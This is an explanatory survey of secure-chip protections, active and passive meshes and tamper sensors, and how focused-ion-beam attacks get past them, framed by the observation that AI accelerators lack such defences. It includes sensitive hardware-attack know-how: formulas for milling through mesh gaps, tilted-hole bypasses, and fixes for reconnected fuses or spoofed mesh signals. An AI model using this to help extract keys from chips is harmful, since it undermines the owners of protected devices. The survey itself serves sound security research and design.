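# Protective meshes and tamper sensors on chips, and how focused ion beams defeat them

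## How a secure chip is built and how it is opened

A secure chip is an integrated circuit designed to keep a secret from whoever is holding it. Bank cards, SIM cards and pay-TV cards each contain one, and so do the hardware security modules in which banks store their cryptographic keys. Cryptography protects data only while the key stays secret, and someone who has the chip can try to extract the key by opening the package and probing the wires inside. To prevent this, designers lay a mesh of monitored wires over the circuit and add sensors for light, voltage and clock disturbances, so that the chip can stop working or erase its secrets when it detects tampering. Attackers usually get past a mesh with a focused ion beam (FIB), a machine that chip makers bought to repair prototypes. AI accelerators, the data-centre processors that train and run AI models, generally seem to lack these protections,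 and what it would take to add them depends on how well the protections work on the small chips that have them.

### The layers of a die

The die is the rectangle of silicon inside a chip's package. Most of its thickness is plain crystal, with the transistors in a thin layer at one face. Over the transistors, the manufacturer adds wiring in alternating layers of metal and insulating oxide. Vertical plugs called vias connect the metal layers, which engineers number upward from metal 1, just above the transistors. A final coat of silicon oxide or nitride, called the passivation, seals the stack against the environment. The face with the wiring is the front side, and the bare silicon face opposite it is the back side.

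Kömmerling and Kuhn noted in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (1999) that most smartcard processors of the time had two metal layers and features of 0.5 to 1 micrometre, coarse enough to study under a good optical microscope. A modern processor can have more than ten metal layers. Wang, Shi and colleagues point out in *Probing Assessment Framework and Evaluation of Antiprobing Solutions* (2019) that wires in the top layers have to be much wider and further apart than wires lower down. This matters a good deal for a mesh, which designers usually put at the top.

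The package determines which face of the die an attacker reaches first. In the older style, the die sits face up, and fine bond wires connect pads on its front to the package's pins. Removing the plastic above it exposes the passivation and the top metal. In a flip-chip package, the die lies face down on an array of solder bumps, which allows more and shorter connections, and its silicon back faces outward. *Si Substrate Backside* (Nagata and Miki, 2024) describes the back as an open surface, because the bumps and the board hide the circuit side but nothing comparable covers the back. Often its only cover is a metal lid. The laser experiments in *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) included an FPGA (a chip whose logic the customer configures) that ships as a bare flip-chip die and needed no preparation. The same paper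 observes that flip-chip packages are becoming more common for chips made at 20 nanometres and below.

An exposed back is useful to an attacker because silicon is partly transparent to infrared light. Switching transistors also emit a few infrared photons, which escape through the back. Failure analysts, the engineers who find out why chips break, had already moved to this side. *Flip-Chip and Backside Techniques* (Cole, Fishgrab and colleagues, 2019), a tutorial from Sandia National Laboratories and Infineon, attributes the move to flip-chip packaging and the growing number of metal layers, which block the view from the front. Some of the newest manufacturing processes route the power supply along the back of the wafer, which puts metal on a previously bare surface.

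### What an attacker wants, and how far in they have to go

Keys are the obvious target, but *Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits* (Wang, Forte and colleagues, 2017) lists several others: firmware, the configuration file of an FPGA, personal data, the random numbers used in cryptographic protocols, and the settings that control who can use which of the device's functions. Those settings are often stored in fuses, which the manufacturer blows after testing. Kömmerling and Kuhn report that attackers reconnected blown fuses on smartcard processors, then used the re-enabled test circuit to dump the entire memory. Sometimes an attacker can simply disable a check without first reading anything secret. *Semi-invasive attacks* (Skorobogatov, 2005) shows a small microcontroller whose read-out protection fails when a single wire is cut.

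Researchers classify physical attacks by how much of the chip they disturb. In a non-invasive attack, the attacker leaves the package closed and measures timing or power consumption, or disrupts the computation with a glitch, a brief disturbance of the voltage or clock. In an invasive attack, the attacker opens the package and makes electrical contact with the wiring or alters it. In his thesis, Skorobogatov introduced the term "semi-invasive" for attacks between these two, in which the attacker opens the package but leaves the passivation intact, and works through it or through the silicon with light, heat or radiation.

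Researchers are still developing semi-invasive attacks. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) looked for the faint light of a security register on the RP2350, a current microcontroller, to narrow down where to aim a laser. Pulses at two neighbouring spots switched a disabled debug port back on, and the attack then recovered a 128-bit test secret. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle* puts the cost of a basic laser set-up for optical attacks at around $100,000 and a fuller one at around $1 million.

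The classes of attack differ in the time and knowledge they require as well as in their tools. Kömmerling and Kuhn point out that designing a non-invasive attack takes detailed knowledge of the processor and its software. Once it is designed, the attacker can usually repeat it within seconds on any card of the same type, and the card's owner may never notice. Microprobing, which means touching a wire inside the running chip to read or force its signal, needs little prior knowledge, but it takes hours or weeks in a laboratory for each chip and ruins the package. In the pay-TV piracy of the 1990s, they often saw pirates combine the two by opening a few cards to learn how they worked, then using that knowledge to build a cheap attack on all the rest. The cost of one invasive attack can therefore be a poor guide to the damage, though it is a better guide where every chip holds its own key and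 one extracted key opens nothing else.

### The stages of a probing attack

The attacker begins by removing the package. If the die is face-up, this usually means dissolving the plastic with chemicals, while access from the back mostly requires grinding and polishing. The circuit must still work afterward, because the secret appears on its wires only while it runs.

Next the attacker needs a map of the circuit. Making one destroys at least one chip of the same type, which the attacker strips and photographs layer by layer. The attacker then combines the images, partly with software, into a netlist, which lists all the components and their connections. Kömmerling and Kuhn could already process significant portions of a smartcard processor within a few days. If the design was a standard one, they only needed to map as far as the bus lines and modules the attack would touch. Smaller features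 make this stage more expensive. According to Skorobogatov, electron microscopes replace optical ones at feature sizes of roughly 0.13 micrometres. An engineer repairing a company's own prototype skips most of this work because the layout file is available, and often the designer is too. *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit* (Akerson, 2023) recommends consulting both.

The map gives the target wire's position on a chip that no longer exists, so the attacker has to find the same position on an intact one, where a flat, polished surface or a mesh may hide everything underneath. The attacker must dig without seeing the wire, using coordinates measured from a few visible reference marks, which Wang, Forte and colleagues call the crux of locating it. Focused ion beam machines are good at this, and in 1999 Kömmerling and Kuhn gave their positioning accuracy as 0.15 micrometres, even on surfaces with no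 recognisable structures.

The attacker then digs down to the chip's wiring. On old chips, a laser cutter mounted on a microscope was enough to open a patch of passivation over a bus line. Wang, Shi and colleagues put the limit of that method at feature sizes of about 0.35 micrometres. The usual tool for anything finer is the focused ion beam (FIB). If the chip has a mesh, it should raise the alarm at this stage.

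Once the attacker has exposed a wire and made contact with it, they can read its signal. The usual target is the memory bus, because it carries every value the processor fetches, whereas reading memory cells one at a time is hardly practical. The bus in a 1999 smartcard usually had over 20 data and address lines, and holding a needle on each of them at once is difficult. Kömmerling and Kuhn describe how an attacker can instead repeat the same transaction, record two to four lines each time, and merge the recordings. This requires the chip to do exactly the same thing on every run. They therefore recommended that designers drive the processor from a randomised internal clock, mainly to frustrate non-invasive attacks that also depend on timing. Wang, Forte and colleagues note that an internal clock also hinders probing, since the attacker has to disable it or synchronise with it.

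### What a focused ion beam does

Like a scanning electron microscope, a FIB machine directs a finely focused beam at a sample in a vacuum chamber, but its beam consists of ions, usually of gallium, which are far heavier than electrons. At low current, the machine forms an image. At higher current, the ions knock atoms out of the surface, allowing the operator to dig by steering the beam. To dig faster, the operator lets in a gas that reacts with the loosened material and carries it away before it settles back into the hole.

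Depositing a metal such as platinum or tungsten takes a different gas, whose molecules contain that metal. The beam breaks the molecules apart where it strikes, leaving the metal behind. Other gases leave an insulator. With these techniques, an operator can cut a narrow hole down to a buried wire, fill it with metal and add a pad on the surface several micrometres across, big enough for an ordinary probe needle. The operator can also cut one connection and lay another, and chip makers own these machines for that purpose. When a new design comes back from the factory with a mistake, such a circuit edit lets engineers test the correction on a real chip before they pay for new wafers. Akerson, who works for the toolmaker Thermo Fisher, warns beginners that even expert operators do not succeed every time. A failed edit may end an attack if the key exists in only one device, but an attacker who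 has many identical cards can try again on another.

How narrow a hole the machine can dig depends on its aspect ratio, which Wang, Shi and colleagues define as the depth of the milled hole divided by its diameter. For a wire at depth *h* and a machine with aspect ratio *R*, the narrowest possible hole has the diameter

*d* = *h* / *R*.

A wire 6 micrometres down needs a hole 1.2 micrometres wide if the ratio of depth to width is 5, and 0.6 micrometres wide if it is 10. At a given ratio, deeper wires need wider holes, which are more likely to damage something above the wire.

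Kömmerling and Kuhn gave an aspect ratio of 12 in 1999, Skorobogatov gave 15 in 2005, and Wang, Shi and colleagues gave about 10 as the state of the art in 2019. These figures do not establish a decline, because the last refers to milling and depositing at nanometre scale on silicon chips and the earlier ones to gas-assisted etching in general. Gallium beams have a spot below 10 nanometres, but their effective working resolution is just under 100 nanometres because such heavy ions are hard to control more finely. Helium beams reach about 5 nanometres but remove material much more slowly.

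### Price and availability

According to Kömmerling and Kuhn, in 1999 a modern FIB workstation cost less than half a million dollars, more than a hundred organisations had one, and companies all over the world rented out time for a few hundred dollars an hour. For 2005, Skorobogatov put the price at around half a million pounds new or from £40,000 second-hand, and rental at about £200 an hour.

Focused ion beam machines have become more expensive to buy, but not to rent. *New Dual-Beam FIB/SEM System to Boost Research in Materials and Life Sciences* (2026), from the University of Barcelona's technical centres (CCiTUB), announced a new Zeiss machine that combines an ion beam with an electron microscope, with a budget of €1,228,000. Utah Nanofab's *Electron Microscopy & Surface Analysis Lab Rates* (2025) set the industrial price at $138 an hour, rising to $144 in April 2026, with nights at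 half price. The industrial rate in Clemson University's *Billing Rates* for 2026/27 is $175. NC State has charged outside users $263 since June 2026, and the University of Florida's undated *Equipment Rates* lists $265.70 for the first eight hours and $69 after that. After 27 years of inflation, an hour's rental costs less in real terms than it did when smartcard pirates first used these machines.

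However, these are general-purpose laboratory instruments, and not all of them would work on a chip made with a recent process. Thermo Fisher sells separate circuit-edit systems for chips at 14 nanometres and above and for chips below 7. *Why Every Chip Can Be Hacked With This Tool*, an undated trade article in Semiconductor Engineering, puts the price of the most sophisticated FIB systems in the millions of dollars. The hourly rate also excludes the cost of the operator's skill and the weeks of mapping before the first cut, which may well be most of the total cost for a complicated chip.

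### The parts of a defence

A chip meant to resist all this needs a mesh, sensors and a response. The mesh is a layer of wires over the circuit, which the chip monitors for cuts and short circuits. The sensors detect conditions that accompany an attack, such as light on a die that should be in the dark, or a supply voltage or clock outside its normal range. When the mesh or a sensor raises an alarm, the chip's response can range from a simple reset to zeroization, the erasure of its secrets.

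A bank card has no battery, so it can't erase its secrets while it is switched off. Kömmerling and Kuhn concluded that an attacker could safely disable a smartcard's erasure circuit in that state and then power the card up. They considered zeroization much more effective in larger security modules such as IBM's 4758, which store their secrets in battery-backed memory and so can react at any time.

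## How a mesh detects a cut wire

A mesh can be an active or a passive shield. An active shield sends a changing signal along its wires and compares what arrives with the original. A passive, or analog, shield measures an electrical property of the wires, such as their capacitance. Most published research is about active shields.

### The path of a signal

In an active shield, a circuit called the pattern generator produces a stream of bits. Each bit travels along a mesh wire, usually in the top metal layer, while a reference copy travels along a wire in a lower layer. A comparator receives both and raises an alarm if they differ. The reference wire runs beneath the mesh, so an attacker coming from the front has to get through the mesh to reach it. Wang, Shi and colleagues describe active shields as the most widely used protection against probing.

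When an attacker cuts a mesh wire, its far end loses contact with the generator. Suppose it then settles at a constant 0 or 1. If the generator's bits are random, each one has a one in two chance of matching that level by accident, and the chance that the cut goes unnoticed for *n* bits is

1 / 2<sup>*n*</sup>,

or about one in a million after 20 bits. A short circuit between two mesh wires shows up in a similar way, provided the wires carry different signals: whenever their bits differ, at least one wire delivers the wrong value. In the mesh that Briais, Cioranesco and colleagues (2012), in *Random Active Shield*, designed, every wire carries its own random sequence, unrelated to the others.

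About half the connections in that mesh are vias, and each adds roughly 1 ohm of resistance, which slows the signal. Briais and colleagues considered a slow comparison good enough in most cases. But the comparison needs power, so an attacker who cuts the mesh while the chip is switched off has time to repair the damage before the next start-up.

### Why the pattern has to be unpredictable

The simplest signal is a constant voltage. *ST201* (2007), a teardown by the security company IOActive of a 1990s STMicroelectronics smartcard chip, shows a mesh with a single winding sense line that is connected to the supply voltage and runs between grounded metal strips. The chip does not run if the mesh is broken. But the supply voltage is available elsewhere on the chip, so an attacker can connect it to the receiving end of the sense line and then cut the rest of the line without stopping the chip.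 On newer chips from the same manufacturer, the line carried what looked like an analog signal. According to IOActive's *Infineon / ST Mesh Comparison* (2010), a few minutes of testing showed that a constant high level at the receiving end was still enough.

A changing pattern only helps if the attacker can't predict it. Wang, Forte and colleagues point out that a small pattern generator may be simple enough to reverse-engineer, and the attacker can then feed the comparator an identical pattern from outside the chip. One common source of random-looking bits that needs little circuitry is the linear-feedback shift register, a row of storage cells in which each new bit is a fixed combination of earlier ones. Anyone who records 2*n* consecutive bits from a register with *n* cells can calculate all the bits that follow. Recording these bits would not be hard, because the mesh carries them in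 the layer closest to the surface.

*Defense-in-Depth* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the attacker must not be able to control the pattern either. If the attacker can inject faults partway along the mesh that make the arriving bits match the reference again, they can cut the mesh anywhere before that point without being detected.

A less common design replaces the pattern with a chain of signals and replies. *Modeling an Asynchronous Circuit Dedicated to the Protection Against Physical Attacks* (2020) analyses a patented shield made of small clockless circuits called sequencers. Each sequencer changes its outputs in response to its neighbours, so a break in the chain should stop the sequence from completing. The paper uses a formal model to check whether the shield flags tampering, but assumes that anyone probing the chip will disturb the shield. Because the exchange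 follows a fixed protocol, an attacker who learned it might be able to imitate the missing part of the chain.

### Driving the mesh with a cipher

The pattern is harder to predict if it is generated with a block cipher, an algorithm that scrambles a fixed-length block of bits under a secret key. In the version Rahman and colleagues outline, a simple state machine supplies the inputs, and the cipher turns them into bits for the mesh. Without the key, an attacker can't predict the next bits, no matter how many they have recorded.

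Cioranesco and colleagues (2014), in *Cryptographically secure shields*, based their shield on SIMON, a cipher designed to take up little space in hardware. They combined it with independent mesh lines, so an attacker can't use the signal on one line to fake the signal on another. They describe the shield as provably secure against the best invasive attacks of the time. The cipher only makes the signal hard to fake, so it doesn't help if the attacker's hole misses every wire or they disconnect the alarm behind the comparator.

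Cioranesco and colleagues also say they were the first to describe a chip with a digital shield in the open literature, including the power, metal layers and logic the shield requires. By then manufacturers had been selling chips with meshes for nearly two decades. Briais and colleagues explain that companies usually keep such protections secret, partly because secrecy earns a product a better rating under Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products. Companies now advertise them, however. Secure-IC sells a shield whose data comes from a block cipher, and says an attacker would have to reroute many wires to avoid detection.

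Wires that switch constantly just above a circuit might disturb it, because neighbouring conductors influence each other electrically. To study this, Ngo, Danger and colleagues (2017), in *Cryptographically Secure Shield for Security IPs Protection*, had a set of test chips made in STMicroelectronics' 65-nanometre process. They evaluated the shield's effect on four kinds of circuit:

- a physically unclonable function, which derives an identifier from tiny manufacturing differences
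- a true random number generator
- a secure clock
- an encryption unit for the AES cipher

The first two are probably the most delicate, because they rely on very small electrical effects. Ngo and colleagues also evaluated the shield's effect on side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from measurements such as power consumption. A mesh carrying random bits also consumes power, so it could plausibly add noise to those measurements.

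Estimates of an active shield's area and power overhead vary widely. The product page for Thales' *Active Shield* gives a typical area overhead of less than 3% and a power consumption of 5 microwatts to protect 2 square millimetres at 65 nanometres. In *iPROBE*, Wang, Covic and colleagues put the overhead of a conventional active shield at 402% in area and 440% in power.

Much of this gap probably comes from the size of the circuit under the shield. A cipher-based generator has a roughly fixed area *F*, so it adds a fraction

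*F* / *A*

to a protected circuit of area *A*. Rahman and colleagues note that the overhead is especially large for a small design, such as a single encryption core. A generator four times the size of such a core would add 400% to its area, but the same generator would add only 3% to a chip about 130 times as large as the core. The sources also have opposite incentives: Thales is selling an active shield, while Wang, Covic and colleagues were proposing an alternative to one.

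### Measuring the wires instead

A passive shield is smaller because it needs no pattern generator. It usually measures the wires' capacitance (how much charge they store per volt) or the time a signal takes to pass through them, both of which depend on the wires' dimensions. If an attacker cuts a wire in the middle without repairing it, the part still connected to the measuring circuit stores only about half as much charge, which is easy to detect.

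A wire that the attacker has repaired is much harder to tell from an intact one. The resistance *R* and the capacitance *C* of a uniform wire are both proportional to its length *L*, so the delay grows with the square of the length:

delay ∝ *R* × *C* ∝ *L*².

A detour that makes the wire 1% longer adds about 2% to the delay, if the new stretch has the same properties as the old one. Ordinary differences between chips can be larger than that. Wang, Shi and colleagues allow a typical margin of 10% of a wire's width for manufacturing variation, and a wire 10% narrower than planned has about 11% more resistance. Temperature and supply voltage also shift the measurement. The designer has to accept a range of measurements wide enough that a healthy chip never sets off the alarm, and a careful modification can stay inside that range.

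Briais and colleagues prefer an active shield because of this tolerance, since its comparator only has to distinguish a 0 from a 1. The problem has also been getting worse. Wang, Forte and colleagues note that variation matters more as features shrink, and Rahman and colleagues observe that better equipment leaves a smaller trace to measure.

Passive shields can catch some damage that active shields miss. If a hole removes only part of a wire's width, the bits still arrive correctly and the comparator detects no error. But the narrower stretch has more resistance, which delays the signal, and Wang, Shi and colleagues expect that a passive shield may detect this delay. A designer could use both checks on the same wires. Briais and colleagues suggested this for their mesh, whose long lines have a high capacitance, but left it for later research.

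### How designers lay out the wires

The simplest layout is a serpentine, a single wire that winds back and forth until it covers the area. It needs only one signal, so the circuitry around it can be small. But neighbouring stretches belong to the same wire, so an attacker can join two of them with a short link and remove the loop in between. The STMicroelectronics mesh in IOActive's comparison is a serpentine, with a sense line that usually starts next to the power supply pad and zigzags to the opposite corner of the die.

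In a layout of parallel lines, neighbouring wires carry different signals, and a link between them sets off the alarm. So an attacker has to find two points on the same line and bridge over the others. The Infineon chip in the same comparison has a mesh of this kind, with 20 separate circuits, four in each of five zones. Wires in the same circuit connect at the top or bottom of the die through metal 3, the layer below the mesh, and their spacing varies randomly from one chip design to the next.

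With two metal layers, the designer can run the lines of one layer at right angles to those of the other, or run both sets in the same direction and shift one by half a pitch (the pitch is the distance from the center of one wire to the center of the next). If wires and gaps are equally wide, one layer of parallel lines covers 50% of the surface. A crossed second layer covers half of the remaining gaps, bringing the total to 75% and leaving small rectangular openings. A shifted second layer covers all of the gaps, at least when viewed from straight above.

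Shifted lines therefore seem the better choice, but they only line up if both layers have the same pitch. Where the upper layer needs wider spacing, the designer has to spread out the wires in the lower layer to match. Wang, Shi and colleagues point out that crossed layers can each keep their own minimum spacing. The designer can also route the wires randomly through both layers, which makes the mesh harder for an attacker to read.

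Meshes on real chips can leave much of the surface uncovered. IOActive (2011) described an STMicroelectronics smartcard chip whose active shield had tracks almost 1 micrometre wide and gaps of 1 to 2 micrometres, so metal covered between a third and a half of the surface. The chip had recently received a Common Criteria certificate at level EAL6+, on a scale that ends at EAL7.

### Manufacturing rules and the cost in layers

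A finer mesh is harder for a focused ion beam to work around, so designers generally want the thinnest, closest wires that the factory will make. They also have to follow the factory's design rules, which are meant to prevent defects. Briais and colleagues explain how these rules affect a mesh in a 130-nanometre STMicroelectronics process with six metal layers.

A metal line that ends at a via has to extend slightly past it, in case the patterns for the two layers are misaligned, and the extension gets in the way of the next via. The designer can leave the neighbouring position empty or use wider wires with more widely spaced vias, but either choice makes the mesh coarser.

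Another rule limits how far two adjacent wires can run side by side, because the factory might accidentally merge them. The simplest mesh consists entirely of long parallel wires, so the designer may have to leave out some of the metal to comply.

The rule on metal density is easier to meet. The factory polishes each layer flat before adding the next, and this only works if the metal covers neither too much nor too little of the area. A dense mesh of thin wires normally falls between the two limits.

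Charge can also build up during manufacture, when metal wires collect charged particles from the plasma used in some production steps. If a large area of metal, such as a long mesh wire, connects to the gate of a transistor and the charge has no other path to escape, it can puncture the thin oxide under the gate and ruin the transistor. Briais and colleagues avoid this by having their wires switch frequently between the top two layers, which keeps the pieces in each layer short.

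Under these rules, the mesh is much coarser than the circuit it protects. One of the paper's examples covers an encryption unit of 21,000 square micrometres with 33,792 routing points in two layers. In each layer, that is one point every 1.1 micrometres in each direction, more than eight times the nominal feature size of the process. The paper also gives a pitch of 97 nanometres, which it describes as about ten times smaller than the finest probe tip. The 97-nanometre figure can hardly be right, because the paper's own area and point count imply a mesh about as coarse as the tip.

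The largest cost of a mesh may be the metal layers it uses. Wang, Forte and colleagues say that existing active and passive shields need at least one complete layer, because it would otherwise be hard to determine which wires to cover. Manufacturing costs rise with the number of layers. The Infineon and STMicroelectronics chips had four metal layers, so a mesh in the top one took up a quarter of them. On a chip with twelve layers, a one-layer mesh would take up a twelfth of them, and a two-layer mesh would take up a sixth.

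A mesh on a lower layer could use finer wires, but if it filled that layer, it would cut off the layers above from the rest of the circuit. Wang, Forte and colleagues suggested instead building an internal shield from wires the chip already needs, as long as their signals are not secret. Wang, Covic and colleagues evaluated two internal shields, which added 0.7% and 1.4% to the area of the design and about 12% and 18% to its wiring. In the same comparison, a conventional active shield added 407% to the wiring. Internal shields therefore look attractive for large chips, but they depend on the designer correctly identifying the wires that need protection.

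### What a mesh leaves unprotected

When an attacker strips a chip to map its circuit, the mesh is just another layer of metal to remove. IOActive removed the mesh from a 1997 smartcard chip whose markings no longer revealed the model. The exposed circuit was recognisable as the ST16601, which dated from 1994.

Briais and colleagues accept that shielding offers no protection against this kind of reverse engineering. They recommend keeping keys in non-volatile memory such as EEPROM, which stores bits as electric charge, because optical images show the wires and gates but usually not the stored data. This advice is weaker against an attacker with better microscopes. Rahman and colleagues list several techniques that detect the stored charge directly. They discuss encrypting the memory as a remedy, but the decryption key must then be on the chip too.

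The mesh also covers only the front of the die. Cioranesco and colleagues proposed protecting both sides with through-silicon vias, metal connections that run vertically through the silicon. Three years later, Wang, Forte and colleagues still knew of no method that adequately prevented probing from the back.

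## Reaching a wire through the gaps in the mesh

Every mesh has gaps between its wires. In a bypass attack, the attacker digs a hole narrow enough to fit through one of these gaps and reaches the circuit below while the mesh keeps working.

### How narrow the hole has to be

A focused ion beam digs a roughly cone-shaped hole with its tip at the target wire. If the wire is a distance *D* below the mesh and the machine's aspect ratio is *R*, the hole is *D* / *R* wide at the mesh. The wire's depth below the chip's surface does not affect this width.

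The attacker can't use the full width of the gap. After digging, they fill the hole with metal to bring the signal to the surface, and metal that comes too close to a mesh wire can delay that wire's own signal. Wang, Shi and colleagues assume that attackers leave some insulation on each side to prevent this. They also allow for mesh wires that come out wider than planned. The hole then fits only if

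*D* / *R* < *P* − *W* − 2*M* − 2*S*,

where

- *P* is the pitch of the mesh
- *W* is the width of a mesh wire
- *M* is the margin for manufacturing variation, typically 10% of *W*
- *S* is the space between the hole and the nearest mesh wire, for which they use the smallest spacing that the factory allows between wires

*P* − *W* is the gap between two wires, and *M* and *S* count twice because the hole has a wire on either side. Solving for *R* gives the highest aspect ratio that the mesh can resist:

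*R* = *D* / (*P* − *W* − 2*M* − 2*S*).

Suppose the target lies 2 micrometres below a mesh with wires 0.3 micrometres wide, *M* is 0.03 micrometres and *S* is 0.05 micrometres. With a pitch of 0.6 micrometres, the gap is 0.3 micrometres wide, but the attacker can use only 0.14 micrometres of it, so the mesh resists aspect ratios up to about 14. With a pitch of 0.9 micrometres, the usable width is 0.44 micrometres and the limit drops to about 4.5. Increasing the pitch by 50% therefore cuts the limit by more than two thirds.

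At a pitch of 0.46 micrometres, the gaps are too narrow for any machine to get through without coming too close to a wire. The designer can also narrow the gaps by widening the wires. If the wires in the coarser mesh were 0.6 micrometres wide and the margin grew to 0.06, the limit would rise from 4.5 to 25. The factory's rules on spacing and metal density restrict how wide the wires can be.

### What the machines can do

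The finer of these two meshes would stop a machine with the 1999 aspect ratio of 12, but not quite one with the 2005 ratio of 15. The coarser mesh would stop neither. *A Layout-driven Framework to Assess Vulnerability of ICs to Microprobing Attacks* (Shi, Asadizanjani and colleagues, 2016) gives the state-of-the-art ratio as 8.3, compared with about 10 in 2019. The 8.3 and the 10 come from the same 2014 study, so the difference probably doesn't reflect better machines.

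*A Physical Design Flow Against Front-Side Probing Attacks by Internal Shielding* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) gives a maximum aspect ratio of about 30 for cutting a hole with a modern machine, but only about 10 for filling one with metal. The gas that supplies the metal has to reach the bottom of the hole, and in a very narrow hole, metal can block the way before it does. The limit of 10 applies to an attacker who wants to read a wire, because that requires an unbroken metal path to the surface. An attacker who only wants to cut a wire doesn't need to fill the hole, and so may be able to get through a mesh that prevents probing.

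### Why the top layer is a poor place for a mesh

A mesh in a high layer benefits from a larger *D*, because the hole must be deeper and therefore wider at the mesh. But the wires in high layers also have a larger pitch. To see which effect is stronger, Wang, Shi and colleagues calculated the limit for each layer of two nine-layer processes, using design libraries from the software company Synopsys. The table gives some of the highest aspect ratios that a single-layer mesh could resist.

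| Mesh layer | 32 nm process, target in metal 1 | 32 nm process, target in metal 4 | 90 nm process, target in metal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (top) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 13.2 | – | 16.9 |

The top layer, where designers usually put the mesh, is one of the worst places for it. In the 32-nanometre process, wires on the top layer have a pitch of 2.4 micrometres, four times that of layer 6, and the extra depth doesn't make up for the wider gaps. Even a machine with half the aspect ratio of the best ones could get through. A mesh on layer 4 protects better than one on layer 6, but the secret wires would then have to fit into the few, already crowded layers below it.

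The crowding also makes the lower layers less protective in practice than in theory. *iPROBE* recalculated the limits for meshes that its design software could fit into the layout of an encryption circuit. For a target in metal 1, the limit for a mesh in layer 4 fell from 13.2 to 9.4, while the limit for layer 6 stayed at 9.0.

All these figures assume that the attacker stays well clear of the mesh wires. But the comparator in an active shield may detect damage only when a wire breaks completely, which lets an attacker dig a wider hole. An earlier paper by Wang, Shi and colleagues, also titled *A Physical Design Flow against Front-side Probing Attacks by Internal Shielding*, assumes that a wire must break completely. With the same 32-nanometre library and a target in metal 1, the limit was 4.0 rather than 9.0 for a mesh in layer 6, and 1.7 rather than 3.3 for one in the top layer. The strength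 of a mesh therefore depends heavily on how much damage it takes to trigger the alarm.

An attacker can also shave off part of a mesh wire and deposit insulation over the cut edge. This takes more time, and a passive shield might detect the change in the signal's delay. It helps little in the 32-nanometre process, where most mesh wires are only 6 nanometres wider than they need to be to carry their signal. In the 90-nanometre process, it lowers the limit for a mesh in layer 4 from 16.9 to 13.5.

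### How much of a wire the attacker can reach

Even when the attacker's machine exceeds the limit, the mesh may still protect parts of the target wire. Shi and colleagues introduced the exposed area to measure the part of a target wire that a hole of a given aspect ratio can reach without cutting a wire above it. For each wire above the target, their software marks the zone where the center of a hole would be too close to that wire. The unmarked part of the target is exposed. Wang, Shi and colleagues later excluded patches that are too small for a working electrical contact.

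For a single layer of parallel mesh wires, the exposed strip in each gap has the width

*P* − *W* − 2*M* − 2*S* − *D* / *R*,

and dividing this by *P* gives the exposed share of the surface. In the example with a pitch of 0.9 micrometres, a machine with an aspect ratio of 5 could reach about 4% of the surface. With an aspect ratio of 10, it could reach 27%. An attacker needs only one suitable spot on each target wire, and a long wire offers many places to look for one.

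Shi and colleagues applied their software to the layout of a processor core, the OpenSPARC T1, in a 32-nanometre process. Without a mesh, at an aspect ratio of 10, 89% of the area of 128 long wires was exposed, as was 82% of the area of 5,000 wires in the lowest four layers. They chose the long wires because they resemble data buses. They then added a mesh to the top layer, with wires and gaps both 2 micrometres wide. At an aspect ratio of 5, 79% of the area of the long wires was still exposed, and at 9 and above, the mesh made no difference. These are calculations on a layout, and they count only complete cuts as detectable.

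The 2019 test by Wang, Shi and colleagues was also a calculation. They used the layout of a chip with a processor, an AES encryption unit and several other blocks, and compared three groups of target wires:

- the wires that carry the encryption key inside the AES unit
- a 32-bit data bus from the processor to the AES unit
- the wires for a second key, without which the processor doesn't work correctly, a measure against unauthorised copies

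The bus was the most exposed, both in total area and as a share of its own area. Its wires are long, and more than half of their length is in the top three layers, where little other wiring covers them. The encryption key wires were the least exposed, since they are short and stay below layer 5. But keys usually travel over a bus on their way from memory to the encryption unit, so an attacker can ignore the key wires and read the key as it crosses the bus.

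Wang, Shi and colleagues then placed nine meshes over the encryption key wires: four in a single layer, three with crossed wires in two layers, and two with parallel wires in two layers, shifted by half a pitch. Among the single-layer meshes, the one in layer 6 left the least area exposed. The best of the nine was a crossed mesh in layers 6 and 7. A shifted mesh in layers 6 and 8 was hardly better than layer 6 alone, because the designers had to double the pitch in layer 6 to match layer 8. Even the best mesh left a considerable area exposed, and the researchers concluded that active shields are not very efficient.

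This conclusion may be too harsh, because the meshes in the test had very thin wires. In layer 6, the wires were 56 nanometres wide and had a pitch of 608 nanometres, so they covered only 9% of the surface, far less than the wires on the STMicroelectronics smartcard chip that IOActive described in 2011. Wider wires would make a mesh in the same layer much stronger.

However, the gaps on the STMicroelectronics chip were much larger, at 1 to 2 micrometres. For a target 3 micrometres below that mesh, with 0.05 micrometres of insulation left on each side, the formula gives a limit of about 2 to 4. By this estimate, even the machines of 1999 could have reached such a target through the gaps.

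### Digging at an angle

An attacker can also tilt the hole. To break a mesh wire, a hole must cut through the wire's whole thickness. A tilted hole leaves the bottom of the mesh layer slightly to one side of where it entered the top, so it cuts all the way through the metal only where the two openings overlap. This overlap can be narrower than a vertical hole.

Shi and colleagues calculated that the best angle is about 68 to 69 degrees from the chip's surface. For mesh wires 2.5 times as thick as they are wide, the overlap is about 8% narrower than a vertical hole at an aspect ratio of 5, and about 12.5% narrower at 10. The gain is small compared with the effect of the pitch, so it mainly matters for meshes that would otherwise barely stop a vertical hole. Tilting might also let the attacker reach targets directly beneath a mesh wire, which a vertical hole can't reach.

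*A Comprehensive Analysis on Vulnerability of Active Shields to Tilted Microprobing Attacks* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2018) extended the model to holes that slope in any direction. Sloping the hole across the mesh wires helps the attacker, but sloping it along them makes the attack harder. A sloping hole has to be longer to reach the same depth, which makes it 7 or 8% wider at the mesh for the angles above, and when the hole slopes along the wires, the overlap no longer compensates for this.

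This is another reason to use crossed layers. A hole that slopes across the wires in one layer slopes along them in the other, so a slope that helps the attacker in one layer hinders them in the other.

### Hiding secret wires under ordinary ones

According to the calculations, the best place for a shield is a middle layer, where an internal shield goes. An internal shield covers only the secret wires, leaving the rest of the layer free for other wiring. In their 2019 design-flow paper, Wang and colleagues explain how design software can build one almost automatically.

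The designer first tells the software which wires carry the secret. Other wires may need protection too. For example, an XOR gate outputs a 1 if its two inputs differ. If one input is a key bit and the attacker controls the other, they can set theirs to 0, and the output is then the key bit itself. The software therefore gives every wire a score:

score = leakage / (difficulty + 1).
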